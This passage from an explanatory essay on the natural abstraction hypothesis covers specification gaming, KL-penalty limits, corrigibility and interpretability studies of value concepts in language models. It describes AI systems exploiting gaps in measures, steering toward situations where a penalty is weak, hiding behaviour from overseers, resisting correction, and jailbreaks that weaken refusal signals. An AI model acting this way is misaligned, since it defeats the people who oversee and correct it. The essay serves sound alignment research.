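The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best possible, however hard the AI searches. Harm comes from regions where the measure fails completely. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks when it was judged by the number of nails, and big useless lumps of metal when it was judged by their weight.

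The argument is correct, but to use it the engineer needs a concept of a tulip that is roughly right about everything the AI could make. Tests on a sample of flowers cannot establish that, because they limit only the average error on flowers like those in the sample. The inequality requires a limit on the largest error across all of the AI's possible outputs.

Wentworth thinks that some concepts meet this standard, and gives the example of *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking secrets by radio. Ensuring that the radio signal has no correlation with the secrets isn't enough, because a spy may still recover them using more complicated statistics. But if the signal and the secrets have no mutual information, no analysis of the signal can recover anything about the secrets. Wentworth hopes that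 a theory of abstraction could provide equally robust definitions of other concepts.

One of his readers suggested that measures are more likely to stay reliable when there are fewer ways to produce the result they measure. Students can get good grades by being clever, cheating or memorising, so rewarding good grades encourages all three. The pressure of a gas in a box, by contrast, has only a few well-understood causes. "Looks like a tulip" is a poor target because many processes can produce the look. "Grew from a tulip bulb or seed" is better because there are fewer ways to bring it about, but a warehouse full of seedlings that die in a week would still meet it, and the owner would not want that either. Mutual information has an exact definition that covers every case, and it is far from clear that anyone could write one for what gardeners want.

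The engineer can also require a concept that stays natural as the blend of data changes, and include plastic flowers, paintings and laboratory-grown petals in the blend. If the concept had to account for scent, growth and cells as well as blossoms and leaves, fakes would be much harder to make. At some point, a real tulip becomes the easiest thing to make that passes the check. But the engineer would still have to imagine what to include in the blend, and a more capable AI might think of something she hadn't.

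Another option is to limit how far the AI departs from familiar behaviour. Developers often start from a model that imitates people, and subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it does something the original model was unlikely to do. The penalty for always taking an action that the original would take one time in a thousand is about 10 bits. The hope is that this would discourage the AI from ordering 2 million plastic tulips, because no trusted gardener would do that.

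Cohen et al. (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove mathematically that this restraint can fail for an advanced AI. The original model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In a situation that person has never faced, a careful predictor can't be sure, so it gives some probability to many actions, including bad ones. An AI seeking high reward can steer towards such situations, where the penalty for bad behaviour is small. Cohen et al. acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but when they trained a language model by reinforcement learning, they found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose a stricter rule, so far only theoretical, under which the AI avoids anything the trusted person might not do. An AI that followed this rule could presumably do little that its trusted gardener had not already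 thought of.

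## From tulips to human values

People would want a powerful AI to keep them alive and healthy and to let them run their own lives. More ambitious plans would have it pursue whatever people value. The sixth premise is that engineers could find and use the concepts behind these goals in the same way as they could the concept of a tulip.

### What people value and how they value it

"Human values" covers both the things people value, such as friends, health and gardens, and how people value them, including how much of one they would give up for another. An AI could tell friends from acquaintances as reliably as any person and still badly misjudge what someone would sacrifice for a friend.

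Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to make predictions, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. When a 2021 summary repeated the figure, he replied that he had meant the things people care about, and that the 70% also covered the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis was right. He now put it at 85% or more. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures. In a later comment he called himself agnostic about that and admitted that the 2020 essay had explained the distinction poorly. These odds are his own judgment, and no experiment supports the exact figures.

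The things people value could be natural abstractions even if the values themselves are not. For example, people disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to trade for safety, but they could hardly have that argument without sharing some concept of liberty.

One of Wentworth's readers distinguished concepts that most minds would develop on their own from concepts they would need only after meeting a particular thing. Most alien civilisations would probably have the concept of a sphere. Few would ever think of the exact outline of a human body, but any alien that met people would soon need a mental shorthand for it. The reader thought human values are like the outline. An AI that deals with people has good reason to represent what they value, since that helps it predict what they will do. But we should not expect an AI to arrive at human values by itself, or to adopt them as the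 obvious ones to have.

Wentworth's quick check for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. He thinks human values clearly pass. But people's own values are similar to those of others and guide them in learning what others value, so the check may show only that the concept comes easily to humans.

### Alignment by default

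*Alignment By Default* describes how an AI might end up with good goals even if developers keep working as they do now. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values but have no separate representation of them, just as the quantum-field simulation contains tulips but has no concept of a tulip. But real networks trained to make predictions often represent "tree" simply, for example as the activity of one unit or a direction in the activations of a few units.

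Trees are complicated inside but can still be represented simply, so the messiness of human values doesn't rule out a simple representation of them. Wentworth expected "human" to be as natural a concept as "tree", and humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because anyone can see how a tree branches, while an observer has to infer values from behaviour that also reflects habits, mistakes and lack of time.

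The next step is to train the AI on feedback about what people want. If the AI already has a good representation of human values, it can score well by using that representation. The danger is that it learns to predict the feedback instead, including the mistakes of the people who give it. Wentworth suggested that bad data might help, because if the feedback is noisy enough, the AI may never learn that the mistakes follow a pattern.

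In the tulip example, four plastic tulips labelled as tulips were enough to mislead a learner that expected 1% of labels to be wrong. If the learner expects 30% of labels to be wrong, each mistake favours the labeller's concept by a factor of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and misleading it from the same starting point takes 17 mistakes. Expecting more errors also makes the learner slower to learn from correct labels, so the data must be bad enough to hide the pattern but still good enough to teach the concept. Wentworth acknowledged that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

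Given a simple representation of values, he put the chance of success at 10–20%, which makes the whole path about 10% likely to work in the short term. For the long term, he guessed about 5%. He expected the main failure to be deception, though not necessarily deliberate. Developers who try many systems and keep the ones that seem to behave well are selecting for systems that look good to them.

If the path did work, Wentworth thought the result would be close to the best case. The AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, so people could use it to design its successors without small errors growing from one generation to the next. But they would have no sure way to tell whether the path had worked before giving the AI that job.

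### Corrigibility and other targets

By 2022 Wentworth no longer thought researchers should aim first at the whole of human values. In that year's edition of *The Plan*, he proposed finding out which of several targets an AI's own concepts can express naturally. The candidates included human values, doing what a person means, imitating people, and *corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets people stop it, retrain it or change its goal, and doesn't try to mislead them about whether it needs correcting.

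Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility because the usual lists of requirements seemed to him a collection of tricks with no single idea behind them. Researchers at MIRI had also tried to define it mathematically and found that it conflicted with the standard model of an agent that maximises expected value. For example, they found that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want has no further reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from them. It may then resist correction even if its conclusions are wrong. When Wentworth reread this work, he was not very impressed. He thought that a few quick fixes had failed, and that the result mostly showed the researchers had assumed the wrong kind of agent.

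Yudkowsky had argued that corrigibility might be natural. An AI or an alien that knew it could make mistakes would want to be able to correct any AI it built, so corrigibility might have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. Wentworth found this plausible but not conclusive. He would count corrigibility as natural if someone could state it robustly in mathematics, or if it turned up as a concept inside an AI.

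Corrigibility wouldn't let researchers avoid the hard parts of the problem. People value being able to correct their machines, so an AI with the right values would be corrigible to some extent. Wentworth concluded from this that anyone who wants to specify human values must also solve the mathematical problems of corrigibility.

The word "corrigibility" is also used more loosely now. Davis (2026) describes a usage in which it means deferring to human judgment, a behaviour that developers hope to train. The older meaning was a formal property that would take a conceptual breakthrough to define. If a model defers in training, developers have evidence of corrigibility in the looser sense, but they don't know whether it would still defer when it was sure its overseers were wrong.

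Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several more targets: people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, and values. If an owner tells an AI to fill her garden with tulips, an AI that follows the instruction literally could use plastic ones. One that follows her intention would plant bulbs. One that serves her interests might tell her that tulips are poisonous to her cat. *What Is The Alignment Problem* asks what people mean by aligning AI with human values. One reader suggested that an AI should simply follow the common-sense interpretation of its written instructions. That seems easier than representing all human values, but common sense about gardens already includes a lot about what gardeners like.

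### Different minds and different cultures

One reply to the 2025 edition of *The Plan* accepted that natural abstractions exist but made an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular mind is built, such as love, humour and probably consciousness. These may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI. Yudkowsky expects something similar of reflective concepts.

The outline of the human body suggests an answer. An AI that has to predict people will need some concept of love, because people do so much for it. But the commenter also objected that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that may depend on the details of human minds. An AI could have an accurate concept of what people find funny or lovable today and still be unable to extend it as people would. To cover future cases, developers might have to give the AI an indirect goal, such as doing what people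 would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter doubted that an AI would form the concept behind such a goal without being taught it, or that anyone would know how to make the AI pursue it.

The objection applies to narrow concepts such as "friend" as well as grand ones, because people may one day have to decide whether a machine can be a friend.

Wentworth guesses that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole. He adds that the human versions of niceness and cooperation may be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

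The theorems can make the problem of cultural differences more exact. Suppose the separate views of a value concept are two people's judgments about whether an act is harmful, with each answer equally likely. If each person independently departs from a common standard in 11% of cases, they will still agree about 80% of the time. The guarantee of translation disappears at that error rate, even though 80% agreement sounds like a shared concept. To get the guarantee that the tulip example had with 1% errors, the two people would have to agree about 98% of the time.

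Asking more people helps if their errors are independent, just as looking at more petals and leaves did. But people who grew up in the same place tend to depart from the common standard in the same direction. Their judgments stay correlated even after accounting for the standard, so the mediation condition fails. Choosing people from distant cultures avoids this, but keeps only what those cultures share.

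The values people share may not be enough to guide an AI, and somebody has to decide what to do about the values they don't share. Gabriel argues for principles that treat people fairly and could win wide support among people with different beliefs. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add that humanity's moral record gives little reason to think that an AI aligned with human preferences would be safe. They discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that undermine them. At best, an engineer could use a theory of abstraction to identify which values people have, but not to decide which of them are worth keeping.

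### Two players at one chessboard

Even a perfect concept of what people value would not make an AI care about those values. One critic of the hypothesis gave the example of two chess players who think about the board in the same terms, such as king safety and the strength of the pieces, but want opposite results. If both judge that White is ahead by three pawns, White tries to increase the lead and Black tries to reverse it. An engineer needs 20 bits to pick out one concept from a million, and only one more to specify whether the AI should promote or oppose it.

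Good concepts can also help an AI mislead people, depending on what training rewards. Suppose training punishes a behaviour when people notice it and rewards it when they don't. The AI may learn that people dislike the behaviour without coming to dislike it too, and then use that knowledge to hide what it does. Other readers expected shared concepts to make deception less likely, because training could select the right concept directly, leaving the AI with nothing to hide.

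Shared concepts are useful even if the AI turns out to be an opponent. A spectator who knows chess can follow Black's plan because Black thinks in terms the spectator understands. Similarly, an engineer could look for an AI's representation of "the owner would object to this" and check whether it is active while the AI assures the owner that nothing is wrong. She could train a probe for this representation on human examples only if the AI's concept is close enough to the human one. Shared concepts would also let the AI understand her instructions, whether or not it followed them.

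Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks people mainly need to control an AI's motivations, so that it doesn't resemble a sociopath, indifferent to human welfare. A sociopath may still understand other people's wishes very well. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains the theory behind his view. In that theory, one part of the brain can learn almost anything from experience. Another part is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning.

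If future AI has a similar design, the concept of a friend will form in the part that learns, but developers will have to write the rewards beforehand. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses that these rewards are written in code, not natural language. A programmer can't write "be a good friend" because the AI doesn't yet have concepts for the words to refer to. He also expects AI to learn goals that match the rewards in training but diverge from them in new situations. So the programme could succeed completely at explaining concepts without addressing what he sees as the main bottleneck.

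Wentworth's answer is to retarget the search once the concepts have formed. In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, he calls understanding abstraction a robust bottleneck, meaning that many different approaches will run into it. The two views are partly compatible. Byrnes's programmer would benefit from a reliable way to find "friend" in the part that learns, but would still need to connect that concept to the part that sets the goals.

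Another commenter on the 2025 plan doubted that a small edit could make such a connection, even in a person. People do have a kind of search that accepts new targets, since they can decide to work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes. But their long-term values are spread over habits, drives, principles and relationships, and would soon guide their behavior again. If an AI's values are equally spread out, an engineer might redirect it for one task without changing its lasting aims.

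Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* places less weight on AI motivations matching human ones perfectly. Image models can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an AI might behave well because of a mix of strange drives, and so might a more powerful one. This is reassuring for ordinary tasks, but less so for an AI that searches for extreme cases.

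### Value concepts inside language models

Experiments have begun to separate how language models represent values from whether they act on them. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found one direction in chat models' activations that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model would refuse it. Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model classify a harmless request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing how it classified the request.

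Some tricks for getting forbidden answers out of a model weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal judgment of harmfulness barely changed. As with the chess players, the same knowledge could accompany opposite behaviour, here within a single network. The result also supports the more hopeful point, because the researchers could use the surviving harmfulness signal to detect dangerous requests.

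Runjin Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, studied something closer to motivation. They told two open models, with 7 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, to behave in an evil way or to avoid doing so, and took the average difference in activations as a direction for "evil". They did the same for flattery and for making things up. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations made it show the trait. When they trained the models further on various sets of data, how far the activations moved along each direction correlated between 0.76 and 0.97 with how strongly the trait appeared afterwards.

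These directions clearly affect behaviour, so they are more than unused knowledge. But the researchers found them by asking the models to role-play. For a language model, representing an evil character and behaving like one may be nearly the same thing, and neither has to involve a goal that lasts beyond the conversation.

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and found that larger models chose more consistently. They could partly read the strength of these preferences from the models' activations. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Its knowledge of what people consider fair evidently did not determine its choices.

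But answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of a goal. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in the same year that the cultural values models seemed to hold varied greatly with the format of the questions. Most of these experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier. Together, the experiments give good evidence that models represent harm and some character traits, and some evidence that those representations influence behaviour. None of them tested whether a model would pursue a human value through a long task when it could gain by abandoning that value.

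### Four concepts compared

An engineer can ask the same questions about health, harm and corrigibility as she would about a tulip. She needs separate views to reveal the concept, people to agree about what it covers, and the concept to keep working when an AI has a reason to exploit its gaps.

| Concept | Separate views | Agreement among people | Stability under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulip | Blossom, leaves and cells, each of which nearly settles the matter | High, apart from cases such as plastic tulips and bulbs | An AI could make cheap imitations |
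| Health | Blood tests, stamina and how the person feels, any of which can miss a disease | High about a broken leg, lower about ageing | An AI could numb pain or improve test results without curing anyone |
| Harm | Injury, distress and complaints, which often occur separately | High about poisoning, low about insults or dangerous sports | An AI could prevent injuries by stopping people from doing much at all |
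| Corrigibility | Accepting shutdown, accepting a new goal and reporting mistakes, which may or may not go together | Researchers disagree about the definition | An AI could accept every correction but persuade people never to make one |

After the tulip, health is the best candidate for a natural abstraction. Any single test of health is unreliable, but an engineer can combine many tests into larger groups, and doctors from different cultures agree about most serious illness. Harm is a harder case because it mixes facts about injury with judgments about what people are entitled to do. Two people may agree about every consequence of a boxing match but disagree about whether the winner harmed the loser.

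Corrigibility does worst on agreement, but if an AI's concept of it is slightly wrong, people can improve that concept later as long as it still leads the AI to accept correction. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of one of the others, such as health, may resist anyone who tries to fix it.

Researchers could test whether corrigibility is one concept or a set of separate behaviours. They could train many models in different ways and measure whether each accepts shutdown, accepts a new goal and reports its own mistakes. If corrigibility is a natural concept, a single variable should explain all three behaviours, and researchers should be able to infer it from any one of them. If models that accept shutdown are no more likely than others to report their mistakes, engineers will have to specify and check each behaviour separately.
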